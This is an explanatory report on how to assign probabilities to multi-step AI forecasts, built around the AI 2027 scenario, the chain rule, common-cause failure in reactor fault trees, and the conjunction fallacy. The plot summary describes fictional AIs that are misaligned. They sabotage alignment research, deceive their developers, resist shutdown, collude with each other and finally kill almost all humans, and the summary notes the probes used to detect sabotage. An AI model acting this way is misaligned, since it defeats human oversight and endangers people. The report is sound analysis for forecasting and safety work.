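# Can a multi-step scenario be given a meaningful probability? The conjunction problem in AI risk forecasts

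## What is a conjunctive forecast, and what is AI 2027?

A conjunctive forecast is a prediction that comes true only if several things all happen. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often conjunctive, because the outcomes people hope for or fear depend on a long series of events, such as researchers building a certain kind of system, companies putting it to use, and governments responding in a particular way. A prominent recent example is AI 2027, a month-by-month story about the near future of AI that five authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, nearly everyone on Earth is dead by 2030.

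Adding detail to a story like this can make it easier to picture and, for many readers, easier to believe. But each detail could also turn out to be wrong, so adding it makes the whole story less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, made this point in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The mathematics is not in dispute. A combination of events cannot be more probable than any one of those events, since every future that contains the combination also contains each event. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described this as perhaps the most basic qualitative law of probability. People disagree about what it implies for a forecast like AI 2027, and the disagreement is hard to explain without a few terms.

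### The basic terms, on a trip with two flights

A traveller who flies from Oslo to Lisbon for a dinner, changing planes in Frankfurt, will arrive in time only if both flights are punctual.

The word "probability" has at least three uses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes: how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical feature of things such as radium atoms, which decay at a certain rate whatever anyone thinks. Forecasts about AI nearly always use the second sense, a degree of belief. When the traveller gives her first flight an 80% chance of being on time, she is reporting her confidence, ideally based on the evidence. Degrees of belief must follow some rules to count as probabilities. None may fall below 0, certainty gets 1 (or 100%), and if two things cannot both happen,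 the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. She can use these rules to work out some probabilities from others, but they give her almost no guidance on where to get the first ones.

Her beliefs about the trip are easiest to see as 100 imagined trips:

| | Second flight on time | Second flight late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight on time | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| First flight late | 8 | 12 | 20 |
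| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Each flight, taken alone, has an 80% chance of being on time. The joint probability, meaning the probability that both are, is 72%.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another has happened. The probability of A given B is usually defined as the probability of A and B together, divided by the probability of B. Among the 80 trips on which the first flight is on time, the second is on time in 72, so the conditional probability is 72/80, or 90%. When the first flight is late, the second is on time in 8 of 20 trips, or 40%.

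Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. These flights are not independent, because learning that the first was on time raises the traveller's confidence that the second will be from 80% to 90%. This can happen even if the first flight has no effect on the second, since a storm over Germany can delay both and calm weather helps both run on time. A factor that makes several events more likely at once is called a common cause.

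"She will be in time for dinner" is a conjunctive claim, which means it is true only if all of several conditions, called steps, hold. The same trip also supports a disjunctive claim, "She will miss the start of dinner", which is true if at least one of several conditions holds. A delay to either flight is enough to make her late. The probability of this is 28%, higher than the 20% chance that a given flight is late.

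Writers on catastrophic risk also use the terms "conjunctive" and "disjunctive". The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, states that a disaster that needs several conditions together is at most as probable as each of them, while a disaster that any of several conditions can cause is at least as probable as each. The entry also warns that both models are simplifications. Real cases mix the two, as when a disaster follows from A and B together, or from C alone. The traveller's case becomes mixed if there is also a direct flight with a free seat.

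A scenario is an account of one possible future as a sequence of particular events, usually with dates. Suppose the traveller's scenario has her drinking a coffee in Frankfurt and landing in Lisbon at 17:40. The coffee doesn't affect the dinner, but including it lowers the probability that the day goes exactly as she described.

### Who wrote AI 2027, and how

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a shorter scenario in August 2021. By the team's own account, that earlier scenario got many things wrong, but it anticipated AI systems that reason step by step in text, American export controls on AI chips, and $100 million training runs. The other authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas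 Larsen, who had done AI safety research; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. *AI 2027* also reached readers well outside the field, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting from the present day and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a situation as a game, and took comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 relies heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research itself in the scenario, and the authors warned that their forecast is much less grounded there. They thought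 progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described.

AI 2027 is, in its authors' words, their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures", and they said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with medians somewhat later. Lifland explained the compromise on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give other people something to build on or dispute, even when they are unlikely. So the team tried to make the large points match what they thought most likely, such as the timing, the government's involvement and whether the AI turns against its makers, and then filled in details they knew were improbable.

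Lifland also pointed out the opposite problem, that a writer who picks the most likely development at every point ends up with a future that is too ordinary. His example was a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The writer leaves it out every month because it probably won't happen. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few wild events.

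### The plot in twelve steps

The main actor is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever company is in the lead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. DeepCent is OpenBrain's Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain's successive models are called Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on. The numbers below were added for this report to divide the plot of *AI 2027* into steps.

1. Mid-2025: companies sell AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, such as ordering food or adding up expenses. The agents impress in demonstrations and bungle things in practice, though the ones that write code already save some programmers hours or days.
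2. Late 2025: OpenBrain builds the largest datacentres in the world, able to train a model with 10^28 arithmetic operations, against 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. It concentrates on AI that is good at AI research.
3. Early 2026: the bet starts to pay off. With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, making a week and a half of progress every week.
4. Mid-2026: China's leadership commits to the race, nationalises the country's AI research and begins to gather researchers and chips around DeepCent, which is about six months behind.
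5. Late 2026: AI takes some jobs. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30% in the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.
6. February 2027: Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a rival with enough computing power can use them to run the model itself.
7. March 2027: Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, as good as the best human programmers at the coding involved in AI research, but faster and cheap enough to run in great numbers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies.
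8. September 2027: Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. (The authors' table of milestones has this in August.) OpenBrain now makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.
9. September 2027: Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its developers tried to give it, and it secretly works against them. The company's safety researchers find signs of this, but no proof.
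10. October 2027: a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. After the outcry, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 on whether to go on using Agent-4, and the story splits in two.
11. December 2027 in the "race" ending, April 2028 in the "slowdown" ending: OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.
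12. 2030, in the race ending only: a misaligned superintelligence kills almost all humans and keeps the planet for its own purposes.

AI 2027 gives reasons why one of these events would lead to another. Steps 3, 7 and 8 form a loop, in which AI that helps with research yields better AI, which helps more. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only quadruples, because writing code is not the only thing that holds research back. The theft in step 6 matters most in step 10, because it helps to keep DeepCent within two months of OpenBrain, which makes a pause look to the committee like handing the lead to China.

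For step 9, AI 2027 supposes that training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of training is meant to teach honesty, but it cannot distinguish honest statements from ones that only look honest unless someone can check the answer. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of succeeding, advancing AI research and avoiding shutdown, and it treats everything else as a constraint. Its developers cannot read its reasoning directly because, from Agent-3 onward, the models reason in long strings of numbers instead of English. The safety team finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting the topics of deception and takeover. AI 2027 concedes that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will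 be much easier to notice and the story would have to be "importantly different and more optimistic".

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 advises officials so well that they depend on it within months. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, then arrange a sham peace between their countries by merging into a single new system. That system waits until robots can run the economy without people, then releases biological weapons in mid-2030.

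The slowdown ending begins when the 6–4 vote goes the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then trains Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. The company eventually builds a superintelligence that follows its makers' intentions, though the safety researchers cannot be sure of that at the time. China's AI is still misaligned, and it secretly betrays its own government in a deal with the American AI. By 2030 humans are alive and rich under a world government that the United States clearly controls, and a small committee has controlled the AIs.

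The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and they do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for writing two endings. The team wanted to show what success might look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They had also tried to write a version in which the world takes much longer to make AI safe, but could not come up with a believable account of the politics.

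### Two opposite complaints

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the scenario needs too many unlikely things to happen together. He called it "a house of improbable longshots" that fails if any single step fails, and put its probability at practically zero.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site for mathematics and reasoning, criticizes the method behind such objections. It argues that a critic can make almost any claim look improbable, including claims that turn out true, by splitting it into enough steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

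## How is the probability of a chain of events computed?

Marcus's objection to AI 2027 and Arbital's criticism of such objections are both about multiplying probabilities, so it matters which numbers a forecaster multiplies. The traveller has a 72% chance that both her flights to Lisbon are punctual. This is the 80% chance that the first is punctual times 90%, the conditional probability that the second is punctual if the first is. Multiplying 80% by 80% would give 64%, which is too low.

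### The chain rule

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A, and multiply both sides of the definition by P(A):

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

To add a third step, C, treat "A and B" as a single event and use the formula again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The same method extends to any number of steps. Under this chain rule, the joint probability is the first step's probability multiplied by each later step's probability given that all the earlier ones happened. If the traveller also needs a taxi in Lisbon, and finds one quickly on 95% of the days when both flights are punctual, her chance of making dinner is 80% × 90% × 95%, or about 68%. Any taxi shortage on days when storms strand passengers doesn't affect this result, because she has already missed dinner on those days.

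The chain rule requires no assumptions about what causes what, and it gives the same answer whatever order the steps are taken in. People usually take them in order of time because those conditional probabilities are easier to think about.

In the special case where the steps are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B), and the forecaster can multiply the overall probabilities. The whole set must be independent, and checking the steps two at a time is not enough to show this. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, there is a 1/2 probability that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that the two match. Any two of these events are independent. Multiplying all three probabilities gives 1/8, but the true joint probability is 1/4, because the coins are certain to match if both land heads.

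The chain rule needs only twelve numbers for the twelve steps of AI 2027, but the later ones are easy to misinterpret. The twelfth is the probability that AI kills almost all humans in 2030, given that a misaligned superintelligence already exists, the committee voted to carry on, and all the other earlier steps happened as the scenario describes. Someone who instead gives their overall probability of human extinction in 2030 counts their doubts about the earlier steps twice.

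### Limits when the dependence is unknown

Suppose a forecaster knows the overall probability of each step but has no idea how the steps are related. The joint probability still has to lie between two limits, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint probability ≤ the smallest p

The upper limit is the probability of the least likely step, because a combination cannot be more probable than any of its parts. The lower limit comes from adding up the chances of failure. If each of eight steps has a 10% chance of not happening, the whole chain is least likely when no two failures ever coincide. The chance of at least one failure is then 8 × 10% = 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that all eight steps happen.

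| Probability of each of eight steps | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 92% | 99% |
| 90% | 20% | 43% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 26% | 0% | 0.002% | 26% |

So the relation between the steps hardly matters when every step is nearly certain, but it largely determines the chain's probability when the steps have middling probabilities. Two people can agree that each of eight steps has a 50% chance, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still disagree about whether the chain has a 50% chance or none.

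A forecaster who knows a little about how the events depend on each other can narrow the range of possible joint probabilities. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a technical report for Sandia National Laboratories, shows that if two events can only make each other more likely, their joint probability is at least the product of their individual probabilities. By the chain rule, the same holds for longer chains if each step is at least as likely given the earlier ones as it is overall. If two events can only make each other less likely, as with two safety systems where using one spares the other from wear, the joint probability is at most the product. Ferson and colleagues call the belief that an analyst may simply ignore dependence one of the "pernicious myths" of their field.

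Forecasts about AI probably contain both kinds of relation. Fast progress in 2026 makes fast progress in 2027 more likely. A strong public backlash in 2026 might make it less likely, if it led to laws that held AI companies back. Plain multiplication can therefore give a probability that is too high or too low, and a critic who uses it should give some reason to think that the steps are unrelated or that the opposing effects cancel.

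### A common cause

The error can be surprisingly large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress will be fast, and a scenario has eight steps, the number Marcus counts in AI 2027. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is not. In either case, the steps are independent of one another.

Overall, each step has a probability of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. A forecaster who raises 26% to the eighth power gets about 0.002%, or one in 48,000. The true joint probability is 0.2 × 0.9⁸ + 0.8 × 0.1⁸, which is about 8.6%. That is more than 4,000 times the forecaster's figure, even though the forecaster had the right probability for each step.

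The difference arises because the chain rule uses the probability of each step given that the earlier steps happened. Each step that happens is evidence that progress is fast, which raises the probability of the next one.

| Step | Probability that progress is fast, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps | Joint probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 26% |
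| 2 | 69% | 65% | 17% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 15% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 13% |
| 5 to 8 | above 99.9% | 90% each | 8.6% after step 8 |

After three steps have occurred, the forecaster can be almost sure that this is the fast world, so each remaining step lowers the probability of the whole chain by only a tenth. Nearly all of the 8.6% comes from the fast world. Anyone who disputes the figure should therefore focus on whether that world deserves a 20% probability and whether the steps really are so likely in it.

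A weaker common cause raises the joint probability much less, so a shared cause does not by itself make a long chain probable. If the fast world still has a 20% chance, but each step has a 60% chance there and a 17.5% chance elsewhere, the overall figure for each step is still 26%, but the joint probability falls to about 0.34%. Plain multiplication still gives a figure that is too low by a factor of 160, but the scenario is very unlikely on the correct calculation too.

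The same mistake inflates disjunctive claims. If the eight steps were instead eight dangers, each enough to cause a disaster, the independent calculation would put the chance of at least one at 91%. With the strong common cause, the chance is 66%, because the dangers tend to occur together or not at all. Someone who argues that AI catastrophe is likely because it could happen in so many ways needs to check for common causes as carefully as someone who argues that it is unlikely because so many things must go wrong.

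### Deadlines and alternative routes

Scenarios usually have dates, which people can read more or less strictly. Suppose an outcome needs four steps, one after the other, and each takes a median of six months. For simplicity, assume the times are independent and exponentially distributed, so a step still under way always has the same chance of finishing in the next month. Half of the steps then finish within six months, three quarters within twelve, and a few take years.

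The chance that every step takes at most six months is one half to the fourth power, or about 6%. The chance that all four steps are done within two years is 30%, because quick steps can make up for slow ones. For example, if the steps take two, nine, three and seven months, two of them exceed six months, but the whole sequence still finishes three months early. An intermediate condition is that each step is complete by its calendar date (months 6, 12, 18 and 24), so that time saved early on can cover a later delay. The chance of meeting all four dates is 18%.

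Adding up the four medians, however, gives a forecast that is too optimistic. They total 24 months, but the median time for the whole chain is about 32 months, because long delays lengthen the total more than quick successes shorten it. The chance of completing the chain within two years is therefore less than even.

The calculation changes if the steps share a common pace. In the extreme case, all four take the same time, so if the first takes six months or less, they all do. Keeping the schedule and meeting the deadline then both have a probability of 50%. So a critic who shows that a scenario will almost certainly miss some of its dates has not shown that its ending will be late.

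An outcome may also be reached by another route. The traveller arrives in time for dinner if both flights are punctual, which has a probability of 72%. Now suppose that if her first flight is late, she can try for the direct flight, which has a free seat half the time and, when it does, is punctual 60% of the time. This second route has a probability of 20% × 50% × 60% = 6%. She uses it only when her first flight is late, so the two routes cannot both occur, and her total probability of arriving in time is 72% + 6% = 78%.

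The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it, provided that no two routes can happen together. If they can, the overlap must be subtracted. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 2% chance each give an outcome a 20% chance, even though each route is improbable. But a writer can also make an outcome look likely by listing routes that all depend on the same unlikely condition. If all ten routes required a condition with a probability of 5%, their total could not exceed 5%, and at least some of the 2% figures would have to be wrong.

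### Errors in the estimates

So far the probabilities of the steps have been correct. Real ones are guesses, and multiplying guesses multiplies their errors as well.

Suppose each of eight conditional probabilities is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.35. This is an error of 0.3 in the natural logarithm, and these errors add when the probabilities are multiplied. If the errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error of the product is then 0.3 × √8, or about 0.85, which is a factor of 2.3. If all eight errors go in the same direction, they add up to 2.4, which is a factor of 11.

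A forecaster who gives each of eight steps 70% gets a joint probability of 5.8%. If the errors in those estimates are independent, the joint probability would typically fall between roughly 2.5% and 13%. If the errors are shared, the range would be 0.5% to 64%, because the probabilities of all eight steps could be as low as 52% or as high as 94%. Shared errors seem likely whenever one person makes all the estimates, since someone who expects too much of AI will tend to do so at every step. In chains of likely events, the possible errors are also lopsided. An estimate of 90% can be too low by a factor of at most 1.11, because no probability exceeds 100%, but it can be too high by any factor.

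Multiplying the estimates for each step can also understate the probability of the chain when the same uncertainty affects every step. Suppose a forecaster finds two pictures of the world equally plausible. In one, each of the eight steps has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, and in the other a 50% chance. She averages these to 70% for each step and gets 5.8% for the chain. But the chain has a probability of 43% in the first picture and 0.4% in the second, which average to about 22%. As in the common-cause example, the steps share a cause, which here is whichever picture is right. This links them in her mind even if no single event in the world does. As the early steps happen, she should shift towards the first picture and raise her estimates for the rest.

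When estimates of a chain's probability differ widely, a single summary figure depends on the method used to combine them. Suppose five models of a risk seem equally credible and give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 6.9%. Products of uncertain numbers tend to be lopsided like this. One low factor is enough to bring a product close to zero, while a high product needs every factor to be high, so most of the plausible values are low and a few are much higher.

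The mean is the right choice for a decision. If each model has a one-in-five chance of being correct, the chance of the event is the average of their figures, 6.9%. An insurer who would have to pay $100 million if the event happened should therefore expect to pay $6.9 million on average. If the insurer charged only $1 million, based on the median, it would probably never have to pay out, but its average loss would be $5.9 million.

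The median, unlike the mean, shows whether the true risk is more likely than not to be below a given level. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow prefers the median for AI catastrophe and calls means misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The objection has some merit, since a single model contributes 87% of the mean in the example. That is a good reason to examine that model before relying on the 6.9% mean, but it doesn't make the 1% median the probability of the event.

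### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers have worked on these problems for longer than AI forecasters have, mostly because of nuclear reactors. They use two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from something that goes wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. The analyst applies the chain rule along every branch and adds up the probabilities of branches that end the same way. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through possible causes to basic events, such as a stuck valve, for which there may be records. Causes are joined by an AND gate if all of them must happen, or by an OR gate if any one is enough.

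The danger of wrongly assuming independence lies in the fault tree's AND gates, where every input must fail. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing when it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail is 1 in 10,000. Now add a power supply that serves both pumps and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. The chance of losing both pumps rises to about 11 in 10,000, eleven times as high, and a third pump on the same supply would barely reduce it. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The remedy is to include the failure of the shared supply as a separate event in the tree. Later procedures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute reserve the term for dependent failures whose causes the tree does not show.

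Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history, traces this method to a 1953 memorandum by the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford plutonium works, which proposed examining separately each event in the "chain of events" leading to a disaster and then combining the results. Within eight months the company had found that it could not produce realistic figures this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both reactors and statistics. The nuclear industry later borrowed fault trees from the Minuteman missile programme, and in 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set a team of more than 50 people to work on the Reactor Safety Study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, one of the agency's own advisers, asked,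 "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. No commercial reactor had ever had one, so the figure had to come almost entirely from combining the probabilities of smaller events. After fierce criticism, the NRC asked outside experts to review the study, and they published their conclusions in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

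Their most striking example is the failure of three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. For a lower estimate, the study's team treated the rods as independent, which gave a one in a trillion chance that all three would fail. For an upper estimate, they assumed that whenever one rod failed there was a 1% chance that all three did, which gave one in a million. They then took the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) to get one in a billion.

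Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurd because it assumed that the rods were independent, which nobody believed, yet it lowered the answer by a factor of a thousand. An ordinary average of the two estimates would have been about 500 times higher. The choice between a typical value and a mean mattered far more than any detail of the engineering. Operating experience was a better guide. During a test, inspectors had found the whole shutdown system of one reactor in Germany out of action. NRC staff used that one failure in 659 reactor-years of operation to estimate a failure rate four to five times as high as the study's.

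A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown that a common cause can disable safety systems that are supposed to back each other up. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, but they repaired valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. The study's team later tried to calculate how close a call it had been. They treated the failure of the last four valves as random and exponentially distributed, as in the four-step deadline example, and concluded that these valves had a 63% chance of failing sooner than they did. In fact the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which was empty. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that by the same reasoning a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol has roughly one chance in seven of going 500 on the next. The exponential distribution is convenient,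 but a forecaster who knows something about how a process works should use that knowledge instead.

The review group could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low. Some errors had lowered it, but the study had also raised it by underestimating the operators' ability to improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry. The group was certain only that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was too small. It still called the method sound and recommended wider use, with ranges in place of single numbers where the data were thin. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had so far shown. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant that its operators misread. The 1975 study had named small coolant losses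 and human error as important sources of risk, and the review group had complained that the NRC was not giving them enough attention. The tree had helped identify the weak points even though its overall probability was doubtful.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. The catastrophe requires six conditions, joined by AND: such an AI is possible, someone builds an early version that can improve itself, containment fails, people fail to give it safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting. Lower levels of the tree show several ways to meet some of the conditions. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain. The six conditions also look far from independent. A company too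 rushed to contain its AI properly is probably also too rushed to get its goals right, so the tree would need to include that hurry as a shared cause before anyone multiplied the probabilities. Engineers could count failed valves and rods, but no one has a record of how often attempts to contain a superintelligence fail.

### Cross-impact analysis

In the 1960s, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, two American forecasters, devised a method called cross-impact analysis for events that have no such record. Experts list the events that might matter and give each a starting probability. Then they fill in a table with a row and a column for every event, estimating how much the row's event, if it happened, would raise or lower the probability of the column's event. A computer picks an event, uses a random draw weighted by its probability to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities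 of the others according to the table. It repeats this until every event has been settled. After thousands of runs, the share in which a given combination of events occurred is the estimate of its joint probability.

The method makes people state the dependence that plain multiplication leaves out, and it can handle events that hinder each other as easily as events that help each other. It also takes a lot of judgement, since twelve steps need 132 entries in the table, compared with twelve numbers for the chain rule. In return, it gives an estimate for every combination of the steps, not just the one in the story. Because each entry concerns only two events, the table can miss relations among three or more, like the one between the matching coins.

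Experts' entries can also contradict their own starting probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a theft of model weights a 50% chance and a Chinese superhuman coder by 2028 a 20% chance, then says the theft would raise the chance of the coder to 50%. By the chain rule, the probability of both is 25%, which is more than the 20% they gave the coder alone. If they keep the first two numbers, the third can be at most 40%. A forecaster can run this check by hand on any two steps of a scenario. If it fails, at least one of the numbers has to change before the product means anything.

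## Do people overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios?

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman ran the best-known experiments on it, and some of their subjects were professional forecasters judging short scenarios.

### Linda, and a diplomatic break

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

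Expert knowledge did not prevent the error. In a similar test, 103 hospital doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom.

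For the forecasters, Tversky and Kahneman changed the design so that nobody saw both versions of a question. In July 1982 they approached 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension. Estimates were also higher for a dramatic increase in oil prices and a 30% drop in American oil consumption (0.36%) than for the drop alone (0.22%). Students estimated a 2.2% probability for a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake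 that causes such a flood.

This design rules out the innocent explanation that the first group took "a break in relations" to mean a break without an invasion. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, they could not have read it that way, since nobody had mentioned an invasion to them. The design is also closer to ordinary life, where people rarely see a detailed scenario alongside a simpler version of it.

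The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but the results do not show which group was wrong. The estimate of 0.47% for the invasion and the break may have been too high, or the estimate of 0.14% for the break alone may have been too low because the first group had not thought of the most likely way for it to happen. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for both possibilities. An experiment can show that people overestimate the probability of a combination of events only if the true probability is known.

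### Bets on long chains

Bar-Hillel provided such a test in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), by having people choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman described some of the bets in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974):

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
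| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on a single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven, which reversed the order of the bets' actual chances of winning. They overestimated the probability of the conjunctive event and underestimated that of the disjunctive one.

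Tversky and Kahneman explained this by anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust it too little. Here people start from the probability of a single draw, which is far too high for the seven reds (90%) and far too low for the one red in seven (10%). The true chances in these bets differ by only a few points, so we can infer the direction of the error from people's choices, but little about its size. Longer chains leave more room for error, since twelve steps that each have a 90% chance given the earlier ones have a joint probability of 28%.

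Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, examined tasks in which a person succeeds only by choosing correctly at each of several stages, such as a journey with a choice of transport for each leg. *Judgment under Uncertainty* cites their 1972 follow-up work as further evidence that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions.

Most plans are conjunctive, since a project finishes on time only if nothing important goes wrong. Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, 37 students predicted when they would finish their theses. On average, they expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 56. About 30% finished by their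 predicted date. The students had pictured the steps ahead instead of recalling how long earlier projects had taken.

Buehler and his co-authors found no such optimism when people predicted how long *others* would take. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt an AI company's own roadmap, but a weaker reason to doubt the dates in AI 2027, which predicts other people's work.

### Why an added detail can seem to help

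Tversky and Kahneman attribute the Linda result to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a picture they already have. Linda seems like a feminist, so adding feminism to "bank teller" improves the match. One group of students ranked eight statements about her by probability, and another ranked them by resemblance. The two groups' average ranks had a correlation of 0.98. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone got the order right.

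An added detail often makes a scenario more appealing because it explains something. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random for a health survey. 58% of the students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When another version of the question paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29%. Both facts were as common as before, but the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

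Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people naturally ask how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this conditional probability raises their estimate of the probability that both occur. To get the probability of both, the chain rule multiplies the conditional probability by the probability of the cause, which people tend to neglect. For example, someone reading AI 2027 may feel sure that a government would not pause its AI programme just after a rival had stolen the latest model. That judgement assumes the theft has happened, so it gives no reason to think that it will.

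Another possibility is that people average probabilities when they should multiply them. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that a weighted average of the separate probabilities predicted most participants' estimates better than the product did. A simple average of 90% and 30% is 60%, while the product is 27%. Adding a likely step to an unlikely one therefore makes a scenario seem more probable to someone who averages. Averaging would also explain why people judge "A or B" less probable than one of the two. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates) found that this error is very common and does not come from reading "or" as "but not both".

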